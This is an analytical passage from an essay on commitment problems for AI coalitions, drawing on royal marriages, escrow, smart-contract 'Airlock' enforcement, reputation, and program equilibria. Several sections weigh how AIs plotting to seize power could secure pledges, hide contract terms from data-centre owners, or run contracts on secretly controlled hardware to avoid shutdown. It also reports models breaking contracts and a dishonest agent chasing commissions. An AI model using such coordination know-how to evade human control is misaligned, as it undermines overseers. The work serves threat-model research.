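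Benzell and Cooke (2018), in *A Network of Thrones*, measured how much such ties helped keep the peace. They combined royal genealogies with lists of wars between Christian European monarchies from 1495 to 1918, which gave them 88,434 yearly observations of 865 pairs of countries. They counted the steps between two rulers through living parents, children, siblings and spouses. For example, two rulers whose children had married each other were three steps apart.

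A simple comparison found no consistent relationship between kinship and war. But rulers chose marriages partly to make peace with likely enemies, so close relatives may have had the most to fight about. This could hide a peaceful effect of marriage, much as a good hospital can have a high death rate because it admits the sickest patients.

Benzell and Cooke avoided this problem by studying deaths. The humanist Erasmus had complained in 1516 that marriage could not secure lasting peace, because the bond broke when either spouse died. If he was right, a death from childbirth or old age would weaken the tie between two rulers for reasons unrelated to their quarrels. Benzell and Cooke identified 274 people who had died while on the shortest path between at least two rulers. They excluded twelve deaths that might have been political: seven assassinations, four executions and that of a duke hit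 by a cannonball.

The remaining deaths typically lengthened the path by about as much as going from four steps to five. The estimated effects over the next five years were:

| Outcome | Usual rate | Increase after a typical death |
|---|---|---|
| At war in a given year | 4.0% | 1.65 percentage points |
| Starting a war after a year of peace | 0.9% | 0.29 points |
| Continuing a war for another year | 81.4% | 4.1 points |

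The first increase has a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. If two rulers were linked only by a marriage between their children, losing that link would raise the yearly chance of war by an estimated 9.2 points, or 9.5 in the published version that the American Economic Association summarizes. This estimate is an extrapolation, since few deaths changed the network that much.

There is fairly good evidence that deaths mattered because they cut ties. Wars did not become more common after the death of a close relative who did not link the rulers. When Benzell and Cooke assigned imaginary deaths at random 10,000 times, they never got an effect as large as the real one. But war was already somewhat more frequent just before the linking deaths, perhaps because people near death could no longer mediate. The estimate also falls by almost half when the researchers leave out deaths of reigning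 monarchs, so vacant thrones may account for some of the effect. And because the method measures what happens when a tie breaks, it does not directly show that a new marriage between unrelated families would bring an equal gain.

### The cousins of 1914 and the wars of succession

The share of pairs of monarchies whose rulers had a living family connection rose from 11 per cent in the 1580s to over 95 per cent in the 1910s. Yet George V of Britain and Nicholas II of Russia fought Wilhelm II of Germany in the First World War. George and Wilhelm were grandsons of Queen Victoria, and Nicholas had married one of her granddaughters. Nicholas and Wilhelm exchanged telegrams signed "Nicky" and "Willy" on the eve of the war, but failed to stop it.

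This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because when almost all monarchs are related, almost any war between monarchies will be between relatives, even if kinship makes each war less likely. Wilhelm said that his grandmother would never have allowed the war if she had been alive, which is close to the mechanism Benzell and Cooke propose.

The case does show that a pledge has to matter to whoever makes the decision. By 1914 George had little say over whether Britain fought. Of 16 monarchies scored for 1816, 11 had rulers with unlimited authority, but by 1900 only two did. Royal families were losing control of policy even as the ties between them multiplied.

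This also casts doubt on the study's boldest claim, that growing kinship explains about 48 per cent of the decline in war. Benzell and Cooke compare 1495–1600, when 2.99 per cent of pairs were at war in an average year, with 1800–1918, when 1.36 per cent were. They estimate that the older, sparser family network would have raised the later figure by 0.78 percentage points, which is 48 per cent of the difference. But the average over the whole period was 4.0 per cent, so war must have been more common in the two centuries left out of the comparison, even though kinship was tending to rise. Benzell and Cooke call the calculation a rough approximation. It seems best to treat its result as an upper estimate, with much weaker support than the effect of individual deaths.

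Marriage could also cause wars, because it created heirs. Erasmus opposed royal marriages mainly for this reason. Rulers who shared a grandparent had a yearly chance of war about 2.3 percentage points higher than unrelated rulers, though the difference was not statistically significant. France and Spain sealed a peace in 1659 by arranging for Louis XIV to marry a Spanish princess. She renounced her claim to the Spanish throne in return for a dowry, which Spain never paid. Louis cited her rights when he invaded the Spanish Netherlands in 1667. Their grandson inherited Spain in 1700, and the War of the Spanish Succession followed.

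In Williamson's terms, a princess with a claim to a throne was too attractive a hostage. Her marriage gave the other family something to lose by war while she and her relatives were alive, but it also gave them a claim they could later use to seize the throne. A coalition whose members secure their agreement with shares in one another's property runs a similar risk.

### What an AI could pledge

An AI could easily hand over a copy of itself, but the copy would make a poor hostage because the original would survive, and the giver would lose almost nothing if the holder deleted the copy. Pledging the only copy would be a real sacrifice, but the giver would have to prove that no other existed, and its partner cannot search every disk where one might be hidden. A copy may also be worth more to the holder than to the giver, since the holder can study it for weaknesses or put it to work. Williamson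 recommends the reverse, a hostage that is worth more to the giver than to the holder.

Some AIs might care what happens to their copies, as parents care about their children. Threatening a copy would then give such an AI some reason to keep an agreement. But an AI that did not care could claim that it did, so the holder would face the usual problem of judging how much the hostage is worth to the giver.

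Scarce assets are more promising as security, because an AI that hands over half its money or processors has only half left. But almost anyone can use money or processors, so two AIs that exchanged equal blocks of processors would be no more bound than the two parties who exchanged $100. Each AI could instead lock the processors it hands over so that they run only its own programs, while letting the holder destroy them. The holder could not then profit by using them, though it might still want to destroy them if it saw its partner as a future rival.

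The pledge also has to be large enough. If an AI could gain 90 by betraying its partners, has a 0.9 chance of being caught and expects no further dealings with them, it must pledge at least 100. An AI that controls assets worth only 40 cannot bind itself this way. This is especially difficult for a coalition planning to take power, because the gain from betrayal may be enormous and the members need their resources for the plan. Pledged processors could keep running in the holder's building, but money in a frozen account could not be spent. Bank deposits would be useless as security if the plan was likely to bring down the banks. If developers can retrain or overrule an AI, its pledge does not bind them, just as George V's family ties did not bind the British cabinet.

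Someone also has to hold the assets. A human bank or computing company could do so for an ordinary commercial agreement, but AIs plotting against humans would be giving their security to the people they were plotting against. A third AI could hold the assets instead, but it might take a bribe. Schelling describes a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The bet gives him a reason to refuse a higher price, but the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release him from it. A traitor could likewise pay the holder to return its pledge.

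If a program held the assets in escrow instead, it could be written to refuse bribes and to destroy the pledge even once nobody would gain from it. King Stephen could not commit himself to a threat like that, but he could easily see that John Marshal had broken the agreement, whereas a program may be unable to detect a breach.

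## Contracts enforced by courts and by machines

A program that holds a pledge needs a way to find out whether anyone has broken the agreement. A court can hear witnesses and examine documents. It also sets the penalty, and its officials can seize property from a loser who refuses to pay, so the parties need not pledge anything beforehand. A judge has no stake in the quarrel, whereas King Stephen had to judge John Marshal's breach himself and then decide whether to carry out his own threat.

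In the rule *B* ≤ *p*(*L* + *F*), a court supplies the penalty *L*, but *p* becomes the chance that the injured party both notices the breach and proves it. If a partner notices nine breaches in ten and can prove two thirds of those, *p* is 0.6. A penalty of 40 then adds only 24 to the expected loss, which on its own will not deter a breach worth 30. Courts also tend to order compensation based on the victim's loss, not the other party's gain. A member who gains 30 from a breach that costs its partner 20 can pay the 20 and still gain 10. A partner who would have to spend 15 on lawyers to recover 10 will not sue.

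### Hold-up and the gaps in a contract

Contracts matter most when one party has to spend money before the other does. Wyse and colleagues mention a customer who pays a builder for a house that will not be ready for over a year. The supplier can also be the one at risk. Suppose a supplier can build a special tool for 60 that is worth 100 to the customer who ordered it and 10 to anyone else. They agree on a price of 80, which would leave each of them 20 better off. Once the supplier has spent the 60, however, the customer can offer less. The supplier could get only 10 elsewhere, so they are now bargaining over the remaining 90. If they split it evenly, the price is 10 + 45 = 55 and the supplier loses 5, so a supplier who foresees this will not build the tool.

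Economists call this hold-up. A court that enforces the price of 80 prevents it, as long as the contract covers whatever happens. But nobody can list every possible event, so real contracts are incomplete. If the customer turns out to need a feature that the contract does not mention, the parties have to bargain again, and the price falls to 55. If the chance of such a gap is *q*, the supplier expects a price of 80 − 25*q*, which covers the cost of 60 as long as *q* is below 0.8. Even a contract with many gaps can therefore be worth signing, though a customer who stands to gain 25 from a gap will look for one. The two firms could also avoid hold-up by merging.

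A coalition faces hold-up whenever one member has to do its share first. In a coup, an officer who seizes the radio station has little left to withhold when the other plotters hand out the ministries. He can't sue them for the post they promised him. If the coup failed, the government he tried to overthrow still controls the courts, and he would have to confess to the plot to make his claim. Courts also generally refuse to enforce agreements to commit crimes, so firms that fix prices illegally have the same problem.

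### A contract that checks each action first

Even lawful contracts are hard to enforce against AI agents in court. The law does not generally treat an agent as a person who must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. An agent also may not care about a penalty. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore proposes a system that blocks breaches instead of punishing them.

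Their example is a contract between a family's AI agent and a travel agency's agent, which is to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent. The two sides write their terms in a formal language that a computer can check:

- Spending commitments never exceed 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- The agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

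No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree on an "expert", an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews.

The agency's agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which is its only channel to the outside world. The Airlock holds the passport and 300 euros in escrow, money a third party keeps until the work is done. Both sides can check which software the Airlock is running by remote attestation, a cryptographic proof from a sealed processor.

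Before each action, the agent submits a request with a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the terms. The Airlock itself determines what the agent must prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier statement. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the terms hold in situation *s*. The agent may not know everything about its situation, so it must consider every *s* that satisfies *C* and fits what it can see. It must prove *C*(*s*′) for every situation *s*′ that the action could produce from any of these, including situations that arise during the action.

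Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a room for 1,000. It can easily prove, as it must, that 1,900 is no more than 2,000. If the hotel could add a fee of up to 150 euros, the total might reach 2,050, so no valid proof would exist, even if the hotel rarely charged the fee.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a rather dishonest agent. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The expert gives the hotel a 5. The agent asks again and gets the same recorded 5, so it books a night at the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, for 900 euros. The agent then receives an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. It tries to do so, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock blocks both actions because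 the agent has no valid proof for them, without detecting the fraud or the commission.

The agent also asks for its fee too early, while the visa is pending, and gets nothing. Once the agent proves that it has the three bookings and the visa, the Airlock releases the 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back. This prevents hold-up. The customer who ordered the special tool could put 80 in escrow, to be released on proof that the tool passes an agreed test, and could not then bargain the price down to 55.

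Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. The agent finds the proof, and the Airlock needs only a small, reliable checker. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious, as long as the surrounding system works as described.

This guarantee covers what the agent must not do. If the agent does not look for a proof, or cannot find one in time, nothing happens and the family stays at home. A coalition could use an Airlock to stop its members from spending pooled money without permission, but the Airlock could not make a member attack on the agreed day. It could only keep the member's escrow if the member failed to attack. An Airlock also binds only the agent inside it, so a traitor that can run a copy of itself elsewhere can use that copy to inform on the others.

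### What the parties still have to trust

Anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check the software and do not have to trust the machine's owner. But the owner can still switch the machine off, which would stop it from paying refunds. Attestation also depends on chips that sometimes leak secrets, and an attacker who obtained the right key could make a different program pass the check.

The proofs are about a description of the world, which may be wrong or may not mean what the parties think. A hotel can confirm a booking and cancel it a week later. The record of the confirmation is still accurate, but the family has no room. To prove that the room is still available, the agent would need to rely on the hotel's promise to keep it.

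Finally, the terms may not match what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match. The agent could obey every term and still book a useless trip. It could also pass off a poor hotel as a good one if the hotel's description was written to win a high rating from the expert.

They suggest that the parties list each assumption and agree who is responsible for it. For instance, a payment company might promise to respect the spending limit. This is sensible for a travel agency, which can sue the payment company if it breaks that promise. The agreement then depends on an ordinary court for whatever the machine cannot check, and a secret coalition could not go to court.

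### How much an enforcer helps AI agents cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting AI agents to cooperate. They used six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points and tested every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

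The models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. One was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players can each pay into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally, so each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the payer. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other until both charge $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

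The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game. With repetition, the same players met again and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. With reputation, players changed partners every round but saw their new partner's record. A fuller version also showed them the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegated, and defect for a player who delegated alone.

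With contracts, players could agree to transfer points to each other depending on what they did. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points. A player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, so both cooperate. The models themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on them. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

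The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are average payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
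| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because of the public goods game. In the trust game repetition did better, perhaps because most of the models often wrote poor contracts for it. Only 50 to 67 per cent of their proposals would have made cooperation the sensible choice, compared with 83 per cent of Claude's. Surprisingly, more information about reputations made cooperation less common. In theory, it should help players tell a cheat from someone punishing a cheat.

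For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced those with lower payoffs. Cooperation became almost complete with repetition, mediation or contracts, but without a mechanism the little that existed nearly disappeared. Much of the shortfall in cooperation before selection came from weaker models such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to a mediator when doing so was in its interest. Among the models that remained after selection, contracts had almost no advantage over repetition, which needs no enforcer. Contracts are therefore most valuable to a coalition whose members will not meet again.

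These results show the value of a perfect enforcer. The game collected every payment without cost or error, and the players had foreseen everything that happened. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude at other people's expense.

### When agents write their own contracts

Wyse and colleagues had each of six models play a harder game against a copy of itself on 80 small boards. Players spent a coloured chip for each square they crossed, and often needed colours that only the other player had. They earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. Without a contract, they could promise to spend chips on each other's later moves, but they failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

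In one version, the players negotiated which squares each would cover for the other, and a program transferred the chips automatically. A player who had too few chips left to honour the contract scored zero. The players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where one player needed help and the other did not, the weaker player's average score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

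Another version left the contract in ordinary language, and a separate AI model read the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the contract covered it. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with coded contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, although the players needed help with four. Players with coded contracts went on to propose about three further deals per game, while those with contracts in ordinary language proposed only 1.4, often because they thought the contract was enough. That mistake, more than the AI model's rulings, made an incomplete contract worse than no contract.

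Events outside the players' control make contracts even harder to write. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of models negotiate catering contracts lasting 11 weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in about 15 per cent of the contracts, a party should have preferred no deal. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models included no clauses for unexpected events unless prompted, and even then the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

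The researchers then tested whether the models would keep 180 ready-made contracts that nobody enforced. The other party was a program that complied for as long as the model did. Depending on the model and its role, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games. GPT-5.6-Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, because they were following instructions to maximize their own gain. When the researchers prohibited breaking the contract first or told the models that they would deal with the same party again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent.

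These models are recent and capable, so there is little reason to expect that AIs will keep promises just because they are good at making them. Escrow would have stopped GPT-5.6-Sol from keeping the last payment, but it would not have improved the bad contracts and would have made them harder to get out of.

### Judges and programs compared

| | Court | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Small unless someone sues | Formal terms for each contract and a proof for each action |
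| Speed | Acts after a breach, often months or years later | Blocks a breach before it happens |
| Unforeseen events | A judge can ask what the parties meant | The program applies the terms as written |
| Outside help | A state willing to hear the case | A host, a chip maker and services such as banks |

Enforcement by courts is cheap for most agreements because the threat of a lawsuit is usually enough to make the parties comply. If one agreement in a hundred leads to a case costing 1,000, the average cost is only 10 per agreement. Machine enforcement is cheaper only if writing the terms and finding the proofs cost less than 10 per agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues hope to reduce these costs with reusable templates and AI systems that write proofs, but have not yet tested whether the system is practical.

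Fast enforcement matters most when money cannot repair the harm. If a stranger reads someone's passport, for example, a court cannot undo the disclosure. Speed would also matter to a coalition trying to seize power, since the struggle may be over before a judge could hear the case.

Courts handle surprises better than programs do. If the special tool needs an unexpected feature, a judge can ask what reasonable parties would have agreed, while a program either releases the 80 or does not. The parties could appoint an AI expert to decide such cases, as the family did for hotels. This would restore some of a judge's flexibility, but one of the parties might manipulate the expert. Wyse and colleagues expect that the precision that helps coded contracts on a small board will make them do less well in volatile settings. A coalition against humans would be working in a very volatile setting, because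 its opponents would be trying to surprise it.

### Who owns the machines?

A family booking a holiday doesn't need to care much who owns the computer that holds its passport, but AIs plotting against humans would, because human companies own the data centres and make the chips that attestation depends on.

They would still be somewhat better off than human plotters who need a court, because plaintiffs have to tell the judge what they agreed, while a sealed processor can hide the terms from the owner of the building. But the owner can refuse to run a program it cannot read, or cut the power if it becomes suspicious. The members' commitments would then lapse just when they had most reason to betray one another, and they might lose their escrow. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should need approval or disclosure before anyone can use an Airlock. If data centres adopted that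 rule, plotters would have to find somewhere else to run those contracts.

The parties might spread the enforcing program over many computers in different countries, as a blockchain does, so that no single owner could stop it. This works well for digital money that exists only on the blockchain, but poorly for a factory or a bank account, which someone outside the blockchain has to hand over.

The AIs could also run the contract on a machine that one of them secretly controls. Humans could not easily switch it off, but the AI controlling it could, and so could escape the contract whenever betrayal was to its advantage. The members could reduce this risk by each running part of the program on their own hardware and requiring most of them to approve any transfer. Several members would then need secure hardware before the coalition acts, and a coalition that has not yet taken any data centres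 may have none.

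## Relying on reputation, and the problem of the last move

A coalition that has neither a court nor a trustworthy machine can still rely on its members' need for one another. A member who expects years of profitable dealing would lose it by cheating, and nobody has to collect a penalty because the others just stop dealing with the cheat. In the rule *B* ≤ *p*(*L* + *F*), the only deterrent is then *F*, the value of future dealings.

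### How much future is enough

Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and after every round there is a probability *δ* that they will meet again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. If both keep cooperating, each expects a total of

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*)

A player who cheats gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good if

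*δ* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2

The numerator is the cheat's immediate gain, and the denominator is the drop in the cheat's payoff when punishment begins. Tewolde and colleagues gave their language models an 80 per cent chance of another round. That is well above the threshold, but the models still missed much of the possible gain.

The threshold rises if cheating can go unnoticed. When the victim notices a breach with probability *p*, cheating once still gains 1, but the expected loss falls to *pδ*/(1 − *δ*), so *δ* must be at least 1/(1 + *p*). If the victim notices only half of all breaches, the chance of another round must be at least two thirds.

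This threat is easier to believe than King Stephen's threat to kill William Marshal. Stephen had nothing to gain by killing him, whereas a player who expects the other to defect does best by defecting too. But both players would be better off if they forgave each other and cooperated again, so a player who expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear the threat.

Repeating a game doesn't deter defection if the partner never retaliates. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played 30-round dilemmas against opponents with fixed strategies, without knowing how long the games would last. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model became much more likely to defect once its written reasoning identified the opponent's strategy.

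### Working back from a known end

The threshold of one half assumes that the players never know which round is the last. If they know that there will be exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten, because there are no later rounds in which defecting could hurt them. Since nothing they do in round nine can change this, they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to the first. It implies that the players will earn 10 points each, when they could have earned 20 each by cooperating.

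The economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978 shows how strange such conclusions can be. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the rival enters, the chain can tolerate it and earn 2, or start a price war in which both earn nothing. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it tolerates entry. By backward induction it tolerates entry in every town, so every rival enters and the chain earns 20 × 2 = 40. Yet a chain that deterred rivals in the first 17 towns and tolerated them in the last three would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Selten accepted the logic of backward induction, but said that in the chain's position he would fight.

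David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson gave a reason in 1982 why rational players might cooperate despite a known end. A player may not be quite sure that its partner is an opportunist. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the partner will cooperate until betrayed, whatever its interests, and that otherwise it will always defect. In a game of *n* rounds, a player can defect throughout, or it can start by cooperating and defect only in the last round or after the partner does. Starting with cooperation costs 1 point if the partner is a defector and gains *n* − 1 if it is not. It is therefore the better choice if *q*(*n* − 1) > 1 − *q*, which simplifies to

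*q* > 1/*n*

In a ten-round game, any chance above one in ten is enough. An opportunist then has a reason to pose as a loyal partner. It would earn 12 by defecting at once (3, then 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds) and 20 by waiting until round nine (8 × 2 + 3 + 1). Real opponents would anticipate this, so the full solution is more complicated, but Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Cooperation therefore lasts for most of a long game and collapses near the end.

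Experiments show much the same pattern. In 1986 Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 games of ten rounds each. Experienced players usually cooperated until the last few rounds and then defected, and they started defecting earlier as they gained more experience. In 2018 Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found the same shift across many earlier experiments and in their own.

Defection in the last round does not necessarily spread back to the first. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then its timing stabilised because roughly 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating even when it cost them money. AIs may not be as persistent, since stronger reasoners defected more readily in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues. A coalition might survive defection in the last two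 of ten rounds if all rounds were equally important, but the last ones often matter most.

### Merchants who spread the news

Reputation can restrain people who seldom meet if others hear about a breach. Suppose an overseas agent can steal goods worth 30 from a merchant whose future business is worth 10 to the agent. He will steal them if that merchant alone would stop employing him. If ten such merchants would stop, and there is an even chance that they find out, he expects to lose 50 from stealing, so he stays honest.

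The economic historian Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean, worked in this way. Their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. By Greif's account, they hired one another as agents, reported misconduct in their business letters and jointly refused to employ anyone who cheated a member. Around 1055, news spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

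Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They argued that the letters do not show a closed group punishing cheats collectively, and that the traders did business with outsiders and took disputes to court. Greif has defended his reading. Both sides accept that the traders cared about their reputations but disagree about whether reputation was enough without courts. The case is therefore uncertain evidence that a coalition without courts could rely on reputation alone.

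Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast described a more organized way to spread the news in 1990. They modeled the law merchant, the commercial rules that merchants' private judges applied in the Middle Ages. In the model, traders meet a new partner every time. Before trading, each can pay a judge to find out whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. A trader who has done this can also claim damages if the partner cheats. The judge cannot seize anything, but he records anyone who refuses to pay, and later partners who see the record will not cooperate with that person.

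Suppose an enquiry costs 0.1. An honest trader then gets 1.9 from each trade, while one with a bad record gets 1. A cheat who expects ten more trades would lose 9 by refusing to pay damages, so he will pay any amount below 9. Cheating gained him only 1, so damages slightly above that are enough to deter it.

Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this example too, because the rulers of Champagne provided courts that could enforce payment. The system also depends on a judge who will not take a bribe to hide a bad record. He has to expect enough future fees to make honesty worthwhile, so he, like the traders, must expect to stay in business for a long time.

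### Why seizing power resembles a last move

If an attempt to seize power succeeds, it removes those who could punish a breach. The victors control the courts, and merchants or foreign banks that would once have shunned a traitor may have to deal with the new ruler. Only the other members of the coalition are left to object, and a member who has just taken command of the army may no longer need them.

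The size of the prize makes this worse. Suppose the payoffs in the decisive round are *S* times as large as in an ordinary round. Betrayal then gains *S* points and still costs only 1 point in each later round, so cooperation requires

*δ* ≥ *S*/(1 + *S*)

If the prize is worth 100 ordinary rounds, the chance of another round must be at least 99 per cent. The argument of Kreps and colleagues does not help much either, because it depends on a long series of rounds in which loyalty can be rewarded. When only one round remains, the condition *q* > 1/*n* cannot hold.

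Members can foresee this, so cooperation may break down before the last move. An officer who expects his partners to cheat him after the victory has a reason to betray them before it, or not to join them at all.

Seizing power is not exactly a last move, because victory rarely makes a ruler independent of everyone. A general who takes the capital still needs soldiers, officials and tax collectors, and he may need his old allies to command them. This protects the allies only while they are hard to replace. An AI that could fill every post with copies of itself would have less use for its former partners. AIs that seize power together might therefore be less able to rely on future dealings than human plotters, who often still need one another after they win, though they do sometimes fall out.

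### Matching programs

Programs that read each other can cooperate even if they will never meet again. *Program equilibrium* recounts that Howard wrote a program in 1988 that prints "Same Program" when its input is identical to itself and "Different Program" otherwise. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used a similar idea to define program equilibrium. His rule for the prisoner's dilemma, which IsMeBot also follows, is to cooperate only with an exact copy.

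Such rules can support much more than equal cooperation. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that program equilibria reach the same outcomes as endlessly repeated games, namely those in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone. For example, a shared program might use a random draw to let Player 1 betray Player 2 in 40 per cent of cases and make both cooperate in the rest. Player 1 would average 2.4 points and Player 2 only 1.2. Player 2 would still submit the program, because any other program would earn it at most 1. Matching programs therefore make these outcomes possible without future rounds, but the players still have to bargain over which program to submit.

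The rule is sensitive to trivial differences in the text, so it would fail for strangers who write their programs separately. This is more of an inconvenience for members of a coalition, who can agree on the text beforehand.

### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A program can reason about what the other program will do instead of requiring identical text. Duclaux and colleagues study DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, as long as its system of logic proves only true statements.

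Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Such a proof exists, despite the apparent circularity, by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true given a proof of it, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both copies cooperate, and each copy finds that proof.

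*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, 2014) developed this approach for programs with no limit on proof length. Critch showed that a version works with a high enough limit, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result for DupocBot by computer.

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots nevertheless defect against each other, by the same reasoning that makes two DupocBots cooperate. This is surprising because CupodBot seems more trusting than DupocBot. Nobody knew what would happen when DupocBot met CupodBot until Duclaux and colleagues settled the question. They noticed that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. Since no opponent can exploit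 DupocBot, DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

The main weakness is that a complete search through all proofs up to the required length would take far too long in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do without running them. It can also be hard to prove that a search will fail. One of their programs cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, but only after searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and finding none. It is an open problem whether DupocBot can prove within its own limit that this search will fail.

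### Simulating the partner

A program could instead run its partner's code to see what it does. If both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a remedy in which each program cooperates with a small probability *ε* without simulating its partner, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies its action. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it copies that choice. If *ε* is 0.05, this takes 20 levels on average.

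The random step slightly rewards defectors. A program that always defects gets 3 points in 5 per cent of games and 1 point in the rest, which averages 1.1. In general it averages 1 + 2*ε*, so it does no better than the 2 points for cooperating if *ε* is at most one half. The chance of another simulation, 1 − *ε*, must therefore be at least one half, which is the same condition as for the chance of another round in the repeated game. This is an instance of a correspondence that Oesterheld proved in 2019. Simulated encounters replace future ones, so programs can sustain cooperation in a single real encounter.

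The simulation method is harder to use in larger groups. If three programs each simulate both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average. With *ε* at 0.05 that is 1.9, so the tenth level would have more than 600 simulations on average. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) notes that researchers have since extended the method to three or more players, but that without a shared source of randomness it cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's rule can. A coalition could probably arrange such a source, so this seems a smaller obstacle than the computation needed to simulate large AI systems.

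### When programs see only part of each other

Real AIs may get only partial information about one another. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight simple programs, each given the probabilities that its opponent was each of the eight. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed. A program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperated only if the probabilities implied at least an 80 per cent chance that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

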